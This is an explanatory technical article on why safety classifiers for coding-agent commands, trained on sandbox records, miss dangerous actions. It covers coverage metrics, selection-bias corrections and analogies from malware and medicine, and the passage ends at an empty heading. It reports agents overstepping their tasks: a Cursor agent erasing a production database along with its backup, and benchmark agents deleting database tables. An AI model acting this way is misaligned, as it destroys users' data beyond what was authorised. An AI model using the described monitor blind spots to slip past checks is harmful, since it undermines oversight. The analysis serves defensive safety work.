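# Selection bias and coverage in safety classifiers trained on actions a sandbox permits

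## Agent actions, sandboxes and the three meanings of coverage

A safety classifier for an AI agent scores how harmful each action the agent proposes would be. Software around the agent uses the score to allow the action, block it, or abstain and pass the decision on, usually to a person. Developers can train such a classifier on records of actions that ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an action can reach and records what it does. Many dangerous and irreversible actions never get into these records, because the sandbox blocks them or dataset builders leave them out. So the classifier has the least evidence about the actions where a mistake would do the most harm. Statisticians call this selection bias, meaning that the recorded cases differ from those that arise in use because of the rule that determined what was recorded.

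As of October 2026, no study seems to follow the problem for agent commands all the way from collecting the data to reporting the results. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, lending, malware analysis, and text-to-SQL (programs that turn plain questions into database queries).

### What happens to a proposed command

A coding agent is a language model working in a loop. The user makes a request, and the model proposes a shell command, a line of text that tells the operating system to run a program. Other software runs the command and returns its output, which the model reads before it proposes the next one. An action here means one such command together with the state of the system it would run in.

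The definition includes the state because the text of a command can reveal very little about its effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, a routine way to delete old build files and rebuild a program. What "clean" deletes depends on a file in the project. In one workspace it deletes a folder that the next build will recreate, but in another it deletes the source code and the project's whole history. A classifier that reads only the command gets the same input in both cases, so any verdict it gives will be wrong in one of them.

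A permission check acts before a command runs. The oldest kind asks a person to click "approve", and people get bored of clicking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent accept 93% of the prompts. Auto mode automates most of these approvals. It allows file reads and searches without a check, along with edits inside the project folder, since the user can review those later. A language model checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions. It sees the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the output of earlier commands.

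Other checks rely mainly on fixed rules. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that parses a shell command and adds up evidence about its structure, its meaning, the files it touches and its similarity to known attacks. The check allows commands with a low total, denies those with a high total and issues a warning for those in between, some of which it also sends to a language model. The check never receives the user's request.

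A sandbox restricts a command while it runs. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the manual for the coding agent Codex, distinguishes the sandbox, which sets what a command can technically do, from the approval policy, which sets when the agent must stop and ask. By default, Codex can write only inside the current workspace and has no network access. The operating system enforces these limits, so even an innocent-looking script fails if it tries to write elsewhere. Haugland and two colleagues at the software company Cursor report in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (2026) that agents at first kept retrying a command the sandbox had blocked, without changing it. The agents recovered much better once the error message named the restriction that caused the failure. When agents ask to leave Cursor's sandbox, it is most often to reach the internet.

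*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 needed to cross its boundary and went to an automatic reviewer, which denied 7.

### Making one training record

Wu and colleagues built their system, Caper, to rule on commands one at a time and not to gather training data, but it writes down more or less what a training record needs. It first saves a snapshot of the container, the sealed-off environment in which the agent works. It then runs the command while a tracing tool logs every request the program makes of the operating system. Finally it compares the files before and after, and boils the trace down to a short report. One command from their experiments would give this record:

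| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Command | `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, a script that came with the project |
| System state | the container just before the run, with a `.env` file (where programs keep passwords and keys) and no network |
| Execution | one run, three processes, partial failure |
| Observed effects | read `.env`; printed 165 bytes; tried to connect to three outside addresses and failed; made no lasting change to any file |
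| Label | harmful: a dependency check has no business reading credentials and calling out |

Nothing in the command's text hints at any of this. The trace ran to 165 kilobytes and the report to 3.4.

The label in the last row is a judgement about whether the effects fit the user's request, while the first four parts are observations, or at least logs. Deleting a folder can be the purpose of one task and do serious damage in another. In Caper a language model makes this judgement, and here it returned a block decision with a stated confidence of 0.98. Wu and colleagues warn that such a model can misread the report or vary from run to run. A dataset builder could use human reviewers or fixed rules instead, with different trade-offs.

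The observations are also incomplete. Any effect the recorder misses will be missing from the label. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) needed two separate recording channels in *Overeager Coding Agents* because coding agents often read and edit files through built-in tools that bypass the shell. A single run may also not show everything a script does, since the script can behave differently on another day or when it detects a sandbox.

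Wu and colleagues cut the container's network connection because Caper can restore the container from its snapshot but cannot recall data that has left it. Their record therefore shows that the script tried to connect, but not what it would have sent.

### Harm, irreversibility and two ways to be wrong

Qu and colleagues offer a formal definition of an agent overstepping its task. Write $A$ for the actions that the user's request authorises, openly or by implication, and $\Sigma$ for the state of the system: its files, processes, network connections and version history. An operation $op$ is "overeager" when

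$$op \notin A \;\wedge\; \left(\Delta\Sigma^{\text{write}}_{op} \neq \emptyset \;\vee\; \Delta\Sigma^{\text{read}}_{op} \cap R_{\text{sensitive}} \neq \emptyset\right)$$

An action qualifies if the user did not authorise it and it either changed something or read something on a list of sensitive places, $R_{\text{sensitive}}$. The dependency script qualifies because it read `.env`, even though its connections failed.

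This is a little too wide for a safety classifier, since a stray temporary file counts as much as a lost database. Here, a harmful action means one that has an unauthorised effect, in the state in which it runs, that damages data, exposes a secret or weakens a protection.

An effect is irreversible when no available step restores what was there before, so irreversibility also depends on the state. Qu and colleagues recount how a Cursor agent erased the production database of a company called PocketOS in 2026, along with a backup on the same storage volume. If the backup had been stored elsewhere, the company could have restored the data after the same command. An irreversible action isn't necessarily harmful. For example, a user may ask an agent to email a customer, and that email cannot be unsent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that about 0.8% of nearly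 a million sampled tool calls looked irreversible. That figure is a rough estimate, because Claude did the classifying and Anthropic could not tell which of the actions were simulations.

A classifier can err in two directions, and each error has its own rate:

- The **miss rate** is the share of harmful actions that the classifier allows (the false-negative rate).
- The **false-block rate** is the share of harmless actions that it blocks (the false-positive rate).

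The miss rate is a share of dangerous commands and the false-block rate is a share of harmless ones, so their denominators differ greatly when harm is rare. Liu and colleagues work through 10,000 commands, of which 1% are dangerous. Their check catches about 76 of the 100 dangerous commands and misses 24, a miss rate of 24%. It also blocks about 90 of the 9,900 harmless ones, a false-block rate of 0.9%. More than half of its blocks are therefore mistakes, despite the low false-block rate. Accuracy is close to useless here, because a classifier that allows everything scores 99%, slightly above the check's 98.9%, while missing every dangerous command.

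When a classifier abstains and passes an action to a person, the action counts as neither a miss nor a false block, so a classifier can lower both its miss rate and its false-block rate by abstaining more often. Studies also count errors in different units. Wu and colleagues count a false block once per task, however many times the system blocks the command that would complete it.

### A company trains a classifier

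A hypothetical company, whose figures are also invented, wants to train its own safety classifier. Its coding agent has worked for months in a container with no network, and the company has logged every command. Before training, the team removes every command on a list of deletion and deployment commands, such as `rm -rf`, which deletes folders without asking for confirmation, and `kubectl delete`, which removes parts of a running server cluster. The remaining commands are mostly tests, builds, searches and edits.

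Permitted actions are those that the container and the dataset rules let through, and each has an observed outcome. Excluded actions are those that the team removed before execution or the sandbox blocked during it, so nobody observed their outcomes. The team may also have deleted the record of an action that did run, which is one of several ways to lose a label.

The company then deploys the classifier on a machine with production access, where the agent holds credentials for the live database and the servers that customers use. The agent proposes `kubectl delete namespace billing`, which would take down the billing system. The classifier's training data contains no labelled example of anything like this command. More months of logging would not help, because the company's rules keep such commands out of the data. In statistical terms, the command lies outside the support, the set of actions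 with a non-zero chance of appearing in the labelled data.

Neither restriction is unusual. Codex blocks network access by default, and Liu and colleagues ran their attack commands in a sandbox that could reach only the local machine. They also removed commands with dangerous-looking parts, such as `rm -rf` and `sudo`, from one pool of harmless test commands. The billing command is plausible too, since Anthropic's internal incident log includes a case in which an agent attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) against a production database.

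### Three things called coverage

Suppose the company now announces that its classifier has "95% coverage". The phrase has at least three meanings, and they can come apart completely.

Data coverage is how much of the range of actions met in use appears in the labelled data. If 97% of the agent's actions on the production machine are tests, builds and edits, the logs may seem to match use closely even though data coverage for remote deletions is zero. Computing data coverage separately for each stratum, a group of similar actions, reveals such gaps. A classifier can still abstain on actions with high data coverage. For example, a company may have 40,000 labelled test runs, but a cautious manager sets the threshold so strictly that the classifier abstains on seven out of ten test runs. Test runs then have low decision coverage despite their high data coverage.

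Decision coverage is the share of actions on which the classifier decides instead of abstaining. If the company had not built in a way to abstain, decision coverage would be 100%, even though data coverage for remote deletions is zero. The classifier can score any string of text, so it would score the billing command too. An engineer could not tell from that score that the training data contained no labelled remote deletions.

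Statistical coverage comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that output a set of possible labels instead of a single one. These methods guarantee that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 95%, under certain assumptions about how new cases relate to old ones. If the set for every deployment command contains both possible labels, "harmless" and "harmful", it always contains the true one, so statistical coverage for deployments is 100%. But the company can't use that set to decide whether to allow or block a command, and if the classifier abstains whenever both labels remain, decision coverage for deployments is zero.

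### Checks that never trained on a sandbox

The company trains on sandbox records, but many deployed checks are general language models that follow written instructions. Claude Code's auto mode gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a fixed template with more than twenty default rules about what to block, and the Codex reviewer is GPT-5.4 Thinking with a security policy. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes training these checks on sandbox outcomes. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a benchmark for checks of this kind, points out that neither has released an open training recipe, so outsiders cannot rule out such training.

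A prompted model has an advantage over the company's classifier because it brings knowledge from its general training, which presumably included a good deal about what `kubectl delete` does. But someone still needs labelled dangerous actions to tune the instructions and measure how often the check fails. Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary tool calls and only 52 real overeager ones. With 52 cases, a single verdict changes the miss rate by about two percentage points, and the team had also used those cases to tune the first stage of the check. The set is small because an agent must first attempt something dangerous in a real session, and then somebody has to notice and label it.

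OpenAI had the same shortage. Trębacz and colleagues write that internal traffic "undersamples the long tail of possibly dangerous scenarios", so they measured approval rates on real traffic and safety on a mix of existing and synthetic tests. At 7 denials per 10,000 actions, collecting 1,000 denials would take about 1.4 million actions, and some of those denials would be false blocks.

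## How a sandbox determines which actions receive labels

Few dangerous actions have labels, partly because they are rare in ordinary traffic and partly because of the rules of the sandbox and of the dataset built from it. A training record needs an input and a label, and the label must also be correct on the machines where the classifier will run. The rules can leave out the input or the label, or make the label wrong for those machines.

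### Five fates of one command

Take the hypothetical company's command, `kubectl delete namespace billing`, and suppose the agent had tried to use it during the months of logging.

If the agent issued a deletion command that needed network access, the company's list of deletion commands would catch it first, and the software would drop the command before it ran, without logging it. The list can miss a command placed inside a script. In that case the command would run and fail because the container has no network, and the log would hold the attempt and an error message.

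Suppose the company then opens a connection to a test cluster. The deletion succeeds, but it happens on the cluster, and the recorder compares only the container's files before and after, so it records no change. If an engineer also recorded the cluster, the record would show the deletion of a billing system with no customers or invoices, which a reviewer might reasonably label harmless. In some sessions, the agent would have reached the deletion command at step 40, but the session ended at step 12 because an earlier command had broken the workspace.

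| What happens to the action | Input | Label | Correctness of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list removes it before it runs | lost, unless the builders log what they remove | lost | no label to judge |
| The sandbox blocks it | kept | lost; only the attempt remains | at risk if the builders read "nothing changed" as "harmless" |
| It runs, but the recorder misses a remote or delayed effect | kept | present | lost; a harmful action can look harmless |
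| It runs where nothing valuable is at risk | command kept, but the state differs from the state in use | present | right in the sandbox, possibly wrong in use |
| The session ends before the agent proposes it | lost without trace | lost | no label to judge |

The company can count the commands its list removed and those its sandbox blocked, provided it logs both. A record that misses an effect or comes from an empty test system looks as complete as any other. Nobody can count the commands an agent would have proposed if the session had continued.

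### What dataset builders leave out

In *ShIOEnv*, Ragsdale and Boppana (2025) ran commands for Bash, a common Linux shell, in small virtual machines. They recorded the printed output, the exit status (a number indicating success or failure) and the changes to the system. Their 2.1 million records cover 86 utilities. The records have no harm labels because they are meant to train models that imitate a shell, for example in decoy machines that keep attackers busy. Still, commands paired with their observed effects are most of what someone building a safety classifier would want.

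The 86 utilities include the most destructive ones, such as `rm`, which deletes files, `shred`, which overwrites them so that nobody can recover them, and `dd`, which can overwrite a whole disk. Each virtual machine returns to a saved snapshot after every execution, which undoes any damage to the file system.

Ragsdale and Boppana left out commands whose behaviour they could not capture well. Their 86 utilities cover 85% of the commands in logs of real attackers. About another 13% are utilities such as `sed` and `awk`, whose behaviour depends mostly on a small program the user supplies. The last 2% involve more than one system, and a single virtual machine cannot reliably show what they do. The 86 do not include `ssh`, `git`, `sudo` or `kubectl`.

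This dataset has too few commands that reach other systems, but enough that destroy things locally. The company could therefore have run `rm -rf` in a disposable machine and labelled the result instead of deleting the command from the data. A disposable machine doesn't help with commands that reach the billing system. The 2% is also a share of attackers' commands, and an agent that deploys software probably sends a larger share of its commands to other machines.

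Filters for quality can remove dangerous commands too. According to Ragsdale and Boppana, NL2CMD, an earlier dataset of Bash commands, kept only commands that returned an exit status of zero, the code for success, when run. This suited its purpose of translating English into working commands. In a safety dataset, the same filter would remove most of the commands that the sandbox had blocked, since a blocked command usually ends in an error.

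Ragsdale and Boppana tried a subtler filter, which scored each command by how often its result changed when they reran it with some of its arguments removed. A model trained only on commands that scored at least 0.5 predicted the exact result 48.2% of the time, compared with 45.7% without the filter, so builders have a reason to use it. But the score depends on the machine. A command to delete a folder may score low on a machine that doesn't have the folder, because removing some of the arguments makes no difference, but it could still do great damage on a machine that does. Ragsdale and Boppana advise keeping some low-scoring commands anyway, because they reflect what users commonly do.

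Benchmark builders face a similar limit. For *SABER*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 716 tasks to test whether coding agents do damage while they work on a project. They dropped any task in which the harmful action could not execute. This rule makes sense because a task can't test for damage that can't occur, but it leaves out harms that need a real cloud account or a long-running service, unless the builders can imitate that account or service in a container.

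### Attempts without outcomes

SABER starts every task in a fresh Docker container with networking disabled. Its software intercepts common network commands, and some tasks supply simulated services that respond to them. Runtime blocklists and Docker's isolation protect the host computer. As the agent works, the software records each command, its output and any safety-relevant change of state, such as a deleted folder or a loosened permission.

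Some SABER tasks tempt the agent to send data to an outside address, but no data can leave the container. Hu and colleagues can still label the attempt because a change of state is only one of their grounds for calling a run harmful. Another is a command or tool call that matches a pattern written for the task. A language model then reads the run and can add violations, but it cannot remove any found by the rules.

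This gives a blocked attempt a label based on somebody's prediction rather than an outcome. It works in a benchmark because Hu and colleagues set each trap themselves and knew which commands would trigger it, but the company's logs contain many commands that nobody planned for. Even the benchmark's labels needed correction. Wu and colleagues revised SABER's judging rules to correct false positives before reusing 682 of the tasks.

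An approach that takes less work is to give every blocked action the same label. Labelling them all harmless because nothing changed would clearly be wrong for a script that tried to send out a password. Labelling them all harmful because the sandbox blocked them would be wrong far more often, since OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved nearly all the Codex actions that needed to cross the sandbox's boundary, and much blocked traffic comes from agents trying to download something they need. Leaving the label blank is better because it avoids both errors, but blocked actions then contribute no labelled examples.

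When a sandbox blocks part of a command, it can also change what the rest does, so the record no longer matches the command's effect in normal use. For example, `scp backup.tar store:/ ; rm backup.tar` copies a backup to another machine and then deletes the local copy. On a machine with a network, the user loses nothing. In a container without one, the copy fails but the deletion still runs, because the semicolon doesn't make it depend on the copy, and the record shows a destroyed backup. If the agent writes `&&` instead of the semicolon, the deletion runs only if the copy succeeds, so the record from the container shows no lasting effect.

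### Effects outside the recording

ShIOEnv's recorder looks for changes in a fixed list of things: which folder the shell is in, what folders contain, the firewall's rules, limits on resources, the groups a user belongs to, and the shell's own options and variables. It does not check for processes that keep running in the background. The machine also resets after each execution, which stops any such process before it can have later effects.

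Delayed effects are common enough that Hu and colleagues gave them their own task category, persistence. It covers scheduled commands, changes to the files a shell reads when it starts, and git hooks, which are scripts that run when somebody saves a new version of a project. A recorder can capture a new scheduled command, but to label it, a reviewer has to work out what it will do when it runs. Caper has the same difficulty. Wu and colleagues prompt the language model that rules on each command in Caper to consider anything the command sets up for a later install, build or startup, and not to treat the absence of a network or credential effect as proof of safety.

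Remote effects are harder to catch because they occur outside the machine that the recorder monitors. SABER's simulated services prevent real leaks but, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, limit what the benchmark can measure about downstream effects. For example, the record can include a request to a payment service and a canned reply, but not what a real service would have done with the request.

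Some sandboxes allow access to a few approved sites, such as package registries, where programmers download code libraries. Restoring the container to its snapshot undoes a download, because it removes whatever the registry sent. Wu and colleagues argue from this that access to approved sites is compatible with undoing commands, but registries also accept uploads. A command that publishes a company's private library may leave every file in the container unchanged. If labels are based on those files, the command would be labeled harmless, and no error message would prompt anyone to check it.

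### The same command where nothing is at stake

A label can also fail in use even when the recorder catches every effect. In Wu and colleagues' example, `make clean && make`, the effects depend on the commands listed under "clean" in a project file called the Makefile. In workspace A those commands delete the source code and the project's history, but in workspace B they delete only build files that the next build recreates.

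If the company's sandbox held 200 projects that were all like B, the company would get 200 records of `make clean && make` labelled harmless. Every label would be correct, so more careful labelling would not change any of them. The classifier would go wrong when it treated the same command as harmless in a workspace like A.

Suppose that 10 of the 200 projects had been like A. If the records contain only the command's text, the same input has 190 harmless labels and 10 harmful ones. A classifier that reads only the text does best by always allowing the command, which misses all 10 harmful cases. Adding the Makefile to the input would separate the two groups in this example, but harmful code can also be in other files that the command runs. Wu and colleagues built 102 pairs of tasks in which the request and command are the same and only the code of the tool being run differs. They hid the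 harmful code in a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program, which people cannot easily read.

*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) makes the general point with an example from the computers that control industrial machines. An operator types "set machine speed to 100 RPM". The machine has a light curtain, a row of beams that detects when somebody reaches in, and it must stand still while anything interrupts the beams. So whether the command is safe depends on whether the curtain is clear.

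Write $\sigma(c,s)$ for the correct verdict on command $c$ in state $s$, and suppose that $\sigma(c,s_1) \neq \sigma(c,s_2)$ for two states. A classifier $f(c)$ that receives only the text returns the same verdict both times, so it is wrong once. Guessing at random doesn't help. If the classifier gives the verdict that is right for $s_1$ with probability $q$, it gives the one that is right for $s_2$ with probability $1-q$, and the expected number of correct verdicts is

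$$q + (1-q) = 1$$

out of two, whatever $q$ is. A more capable model runs into the same limit.

Taukoor and colleagues then tested four fairly small language models on 15 such pairs, counting a pair as correct only if the model got both verdicts right. From the text alone, each model got zero or one pair right. Adding the safety rules to the input didn't help, and the few successes came from random variation between answers to identical prompts. Adding the state of the machine made correct verdicts possible, but not every model used it successfully. With it, the four models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs right.

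Most of this would not have shown up in ordinary accuracy. On the wider set of 50 cases, one model denied everything when it had only the text and scored 66%. Another allowed everything and scored 34%. The first scored higher only because "deny" was the correct answer in 33 of the 50 cases.

Taukoor and colleagues wrote the commands and most of the rules themselves, and they ran nothing on real or simulated equipment. The fifteen pairs cannot be used to estimate how often a command's safety depends on the state. But the proof needs only one pair in which it does, and the two Makefiles provide one for coding agents.

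A sandbox can also hide harm when its contents don't quite fit the action. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 language models 108 plainly unethical office requests and 21 ordinary tools for tasks such as filtering job candidates or deleting files. In 16,822 responses, a model made a tool call that could change something and had at least one substantive argument. Bonás and colleagues later replayed these calls on an invented organisation with 100 candidates, 50 employees and assorted records, using a fresh copy for each response. The replay changed the organisation's state for 74.4% of the responses.

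Whether a response changed anything in the replay seems to be a poor label for harm. A language model had already classified 15,940 responses as harmful, and 4,178 of those (26%) changed nothing in the replay. It classified another 685 as defensive, such as reporting the request to the compliance department, and 98% of these did change something, since filing a report is a change. Labeling every change as harmful would therefore mark a quarter of the harmful responses as harmless and nearly all the defensive ones as harmful. The language model also makes mistakes (it agreed with a human reviewer on whether a response was harmful in 89% of 83 cases), but probably not enough to alter this conclusion.

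In one case a model tried to exclude trainee candidates who had gone to public school and lived in low-income areas. The replay excluded nobody, because the invented records had no fields that matched the model's criteria. A similar call to exclude single mothers did match a field and removed 8 of the 100 candidates. Bonás and colleagues warn that an unchanged state does not prove a call harmless in another environment, and the discriminatory filter might well have worked on a database with differently named fields. The replay can also overstate harm, because its file-deletion tool may log a deletion even when the file doesn't exist.

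### Malware in sandboxes and on users' machines

No study seems to have measured how far sandbox records of agent commands differ from what the same commands do in real use. The nearest evidence comes from malware detection. Security software on a user's computer can log a program's behaviour, and a trained detector can use that log, called a trace, to judge whether the program is malicious. In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024), Kaya and colleagues tested detectors trained on sandbox traces, using about a million traces of 26,000 program samples that an anti-malware company had recorded on real machines.

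| Traces used for training | Traces used for testing | Performance | With the study's improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| sandbox | sandbox | about 95% (earlier studies) | not applicable |
| sandbox | real machines | about 17% | about 22% |
| real machines | real machines | about 49% | about 52% |

The 95% figure comes from earlier studies, so the drop to 17% may have causes other than the sandbox. The comparison between 17% and 49% is better evidence of the sandbox's effect, because both detectors were tested on traces from real machines and differed mainly in where their training traces came from. Training on traces from real machines nearly tripled the score, while better training methods added only about five points to the sandbox-trained detector. Even the detector trained on real traces scored well below 95%, so malware also seems to be harder to detect on real machines.

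One reason for the gap is that malware is often written to evade analysis in a sandbox. A detector trained on the resulting traces can learn incidental signs of the evasion instead of the harmful behaviour.

This is weaker evidence about agent commands than it looks from the numbers. Most commands don't conceal what they do in a sandbox, and the Makefile in workspace A would delete the source code there just as it would on a laptop. Also, a malware detector takes the trace as input, while the company uses the trace to produce a label and then trains a classifier that sees the command before it runs. So the 17% figure is not a forecast for command classifiers. The study does show that behaviour in a sandbox can be very different from behaviour in use. The comparison is closest when an agent installs a malicious package, because the package can hide its behaviour as malware does.

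### Actions the agent never proposes

A SABER run continues until the agent stops, reaches its step limit or meets an error that prevents further work. According to Hu and colleagues, that error typically follows a destructive action that has left the workspace unusable. In one task, the user asks the agent to test a script that changes a database's structure but also contains disguised commands that delete the users and orders tables. GPT-5.4 ran the script, then inspected it, recognised the loss and stopped. Another model, Ling-flash-2.0, ran it, assumed the database had not been set up yet, tried again and gave up. Both records contain the harmful command and its effect, but not the commands that would have come next if the database had survived.

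Of 9,308 runs with 13 models, 2,043 (22%) ended with damage done and the task unfinished. In another 103, the agent recognised the danger only after it had caused harm, and stopped. Some of the 2,043 runs ended because the agent lost track of the task, not because of the damage, so 22% is a rough upper estimate of how often an unusable workspace cuts a run short.

When a session breaks off early, the missing actions are probably not a random sample. Agents tend to deploy software, remove the old version and clean up near the end of a session, after the tests have passed. Interrupted sessions would therefore contain many edits and test runs but few deployments, even if no list excluded deployments and no sandbox blocked them.

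Blocking an action also changes what the agent proposes afterwards. For example, Cursor's agents did something else once the error message explained the restriction. When Caper blocks a command, it gives the agent a reason and an instruction to choose a safer alternative. The log then includes actions that the agent chose because of the block, which an agent with fewer restrictions might never propose.

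Caper avoids one cause of short sessions by undoing a blocked command, so the agent can carry on in a working project. A company collecting training data could do the same after every destructive command, once it had recorded the effects. In ShIOEnv, no session can end early because it builds commands without an agent or a task, using grammars that specify which arguments each utility accepts. However, its records therefore contain no user request against which to judge a deletion, and they don't show which commands an agent would propose.

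## What the classifier learns when dangerous actions are missing

A classifier trained on the company's logs can learn the wrong probability of harm even if the recorder caught every effect of the logged commands and reviewers labelled every record correctly. The reason is that a command's chance of getting into the logs depended on how dangerous it was.

Economists studied this problem before machine learning researchers did. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) applied a correction for it to survey data that recorded wages only for women who had jobs. *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) brought the problem into machine learning and worked out which kinds of selection mislead a classifier. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) examined outcomes that people can observe only if an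 earlier decision allowed them. In its example, bail, a court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. Similarly, the company finds out what a command does only if the sandbox and the dataset rules let it run.

### From true odds to learned odds

Write $x$ for the input the classifier receives, $H$ for the event that the action is harmful, and $S=1$ for the event that the action ran and got a label. The company wants $P(H \mid x)$, the probability that a proposed action with input $x$ is harmful. With enough data, a flexible classifier learns $P(H \mid x, S=1)$ instead, the probability of harm among actions that ran and got a label. Bayes' rule connects them:

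$$P(H \mid x, S=1) = \frac{P(S=1 \mid x, H)\,P(H \mid x)}{P(S=1 \mid x)}$$

If harmful actions are less likely than average to get a label, the classifier learns a probability of harm that is too low. For example, suppose an agent proposes 10,000 commands, of which 2% are harmful, and the sandbox permits 98% of the harmless ones and 10% of the harmful ones. The permitted commands then include 9,604 harmless ones and 20 harmful ones, so only about 0.2% of them are harmful.

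| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Ran and got a label | 20 | 9,604 | 0.21% |
| Blocked | 180 | 196 | 48% |

Harm is nearly ten times rarer in the training data than among the agent's proposals. To correct a single score, it is easier to work with odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. Writing the formula once for harmful actions and once for harmless ones, then dividing, removes the denominator:

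$$\text{true odds} = \text{learned odds} \times \frac{P(S=1 \mid x, \text{harmless})}{P(S=1 \mid x, H)}$$

The last fraction is the correction factor. Its behaviour depends on what determined whether an action got a label.

### Selection by the outcome itself

A command that wrecks a machine may also destroy the log of that command. If this happened to 90% of harmful commands and 2% of harmless ones, regardless of their text, selection would depend only on the label. The correction factor for the odds would then be $0.98/0.10 = 9.8$ for every input. A learned score of 5% means odds of $0.05/0.95$, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 9.8 gives corrected odds of 0.516, or a probability of 34%.

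| Learned score | True probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.7% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 50% | 91% |

The scores are far too low, but they are still in the right order because the same factor applies to all of them. A company could block any command that is more likely than not to be harmful by setting its threshold at a learned score of 9.3% instead of 50%.

The company needs to know the factor to choose that threshold, but can't calculate it from its logs. The factor depends on the 10% pass rate for harmful commands, which is a share of all harmful commands, including those that left no label. A score of 5% would mean a 21% chance of harm if the true pass rate were 20%, and a 51% chance if it were 5%. The factor grows without limit as the pass rate approaches zero. For a class of harmful commands that never gets through, the factor has no finite value, and the classifier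 learns a probability of zero, which multiplication can't correct.

### Selection by what the classifier can see

Suppose instead that the company keeps every file edit but, to save storage, only one in ten test runs, chosen at random. Test runs are now underrepresented, but harmful ones are dropped at the same rate as harmless ones. The correction factor is so 1, and the classifier learns the true probability of harm for both kinds of command, though it has fewer test runs to learn from.

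Zadrozny tested this kind of selection on census records by making people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training data, then measuring errors on everyone. With logistic regression, which models $P(H \mid x)$ directly, the damage from the biased sample shrank as the training set grew. Naive Bayes, a simpler method that treats the features as independent within each class, did worse with more biased data. So even this mild kind of selection can harm a classifier whose model is too simple.

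The result for logistic regression requires every input to have some chance of selection. The company's list of deletion and deployment commands also selects by visible text, but it removes every match. For `kubectl delete`, $P(S=1 \mid x)$ is therefore zero, the formula divides zero by zero, and the logs contain nothing from which to learn the true probability. Letting through a random 1% of the matches would make that probability learnable, given enough time.

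### Selection by state the classifier can't see

Suppose the company replaces its list with an engineer who checks each deletion against the workspace. The agent proposes `rm -rf data` 1,000 times, and in 300 cases the folder holds the only copy of something important. The engineer approves 690 of the 700 harmless deletions and, by mistake, 15 of the 300 harmful ones. The logs then contain 705 deletions, 2.1% of them harmful. Nobody checks package installations, and 3% of them do harm.

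A classifier trained on the commands' text would rate installations as riskier than these deletions, although the true risk is 3% for installations and 30% for the deletions. The engineer's judgement made the deletions look safe, but the engineer won't be there when the classifier runs alone. Because the correction factor is about 20 for the deletions and 1 for the installations, the classifier's scores rank them in the wrong order, and moving the threshold can't change that order.

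*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) describes the general case, in which a decision-maker uses some features that are in the dataset and others that are not, and both kinds may be related to the outcome. If the dataset contained all these features, and every combination had some chance of a label, analysts could correct for the selection. Without the hidden features, collecting more records doesn't remove the bias. The company could therefore improve its classifier by recording what the engineer looked at, such as whether another copy of the folder existed. But it would still have only 15 labelled examples of a deletion that destroyed the only copy.

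### Heart attacks and untested patients

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, measured the effects this kind of selection can have in medicine. They studied models that use an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle. Confirming the syndrome requires catheterization, an invasive test in which a doctor passes a thin tube into the heart's arteries. In their emergency-department data, 2,437 visits led to catheterization within ten days, and another 65,854 led to neither catheterization nor a stress test.

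Schubert and colleagues trained three ECG models on the catheterized patients, using a stent or bypass operation within ten days as the sign of disease. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with the outcome higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Among catheterized patients, the models had AUROCs between 0.740 and 0.770.

Untested patients had no such label, so Schubert and colleagues checked who had a major cardiovascular event within 30 days. The models did worse than guessing at predicting these events, with results between 0.381 and 0.478. They tended to give lower scores to patients who later had an event than to those who didn't.

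Schubert and colleagues suggest this happens because some cases don't show up on an ECG. Doctors catheterize a patient with a normal-looking ECG only if something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Catheterized patients with normal ECGs are therefore unusually ill, and a model trained on them can learn to treat a normal ECG as a warning sign, even though it is usually a good sign in patients who were not catheterized.

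To test the explanation, they trained more models on data from a hospital in Chongqing, where all 18,909 patients had undergone an invasive examination of their heart arteries. They applied the models to the untested emergency patients. Models trained to recognise heart attacks scored between 0.680 and 0.709. A model for unstable angina, a form of the syndrome that can occur without any ECG changes, scored 0.310. Of the tenth of patients it scored lowest, 34.3% had an event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it scored highest.

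Selection is probably not the only cause of these reversals. The outcome changed along with the patients, from an operation to an event within 30 days, which doesn't prove that doctors missed a case. Even among catheterized patients, the unstable-angina model scored only 0.402 on 30-day events. Its training data also included heart-attack patients, most of whom probably counted as negatives, so it could have learned to give low scores to ECGs with signs of a heart attack.

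Schubert and colleagues' simulation gives cleaner evidence because they knew every probability in it. A model trained on the combined disease label scored 0.378 among simulated untested patients. Reweighting the training data using only the ECG signal did not change that score, but also using the doctors' hidden information raised it to 0.638. The reversal appeared only when testing was selective and some cases were undetectable from the input.

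The engineer passes deletions that seem safe, so the classifier would usually score dangerous-looking agent commands too low. The error with ECGs is in the opposite direction, because doctors test patients who seem ill and harmless-looking ECGs therefore get scores that are too high. The size of the error for commands depends on how much the engineer knows that the classifier doesn't, so it can't be predicted from the medical figures.

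### Two worlds with the same logs

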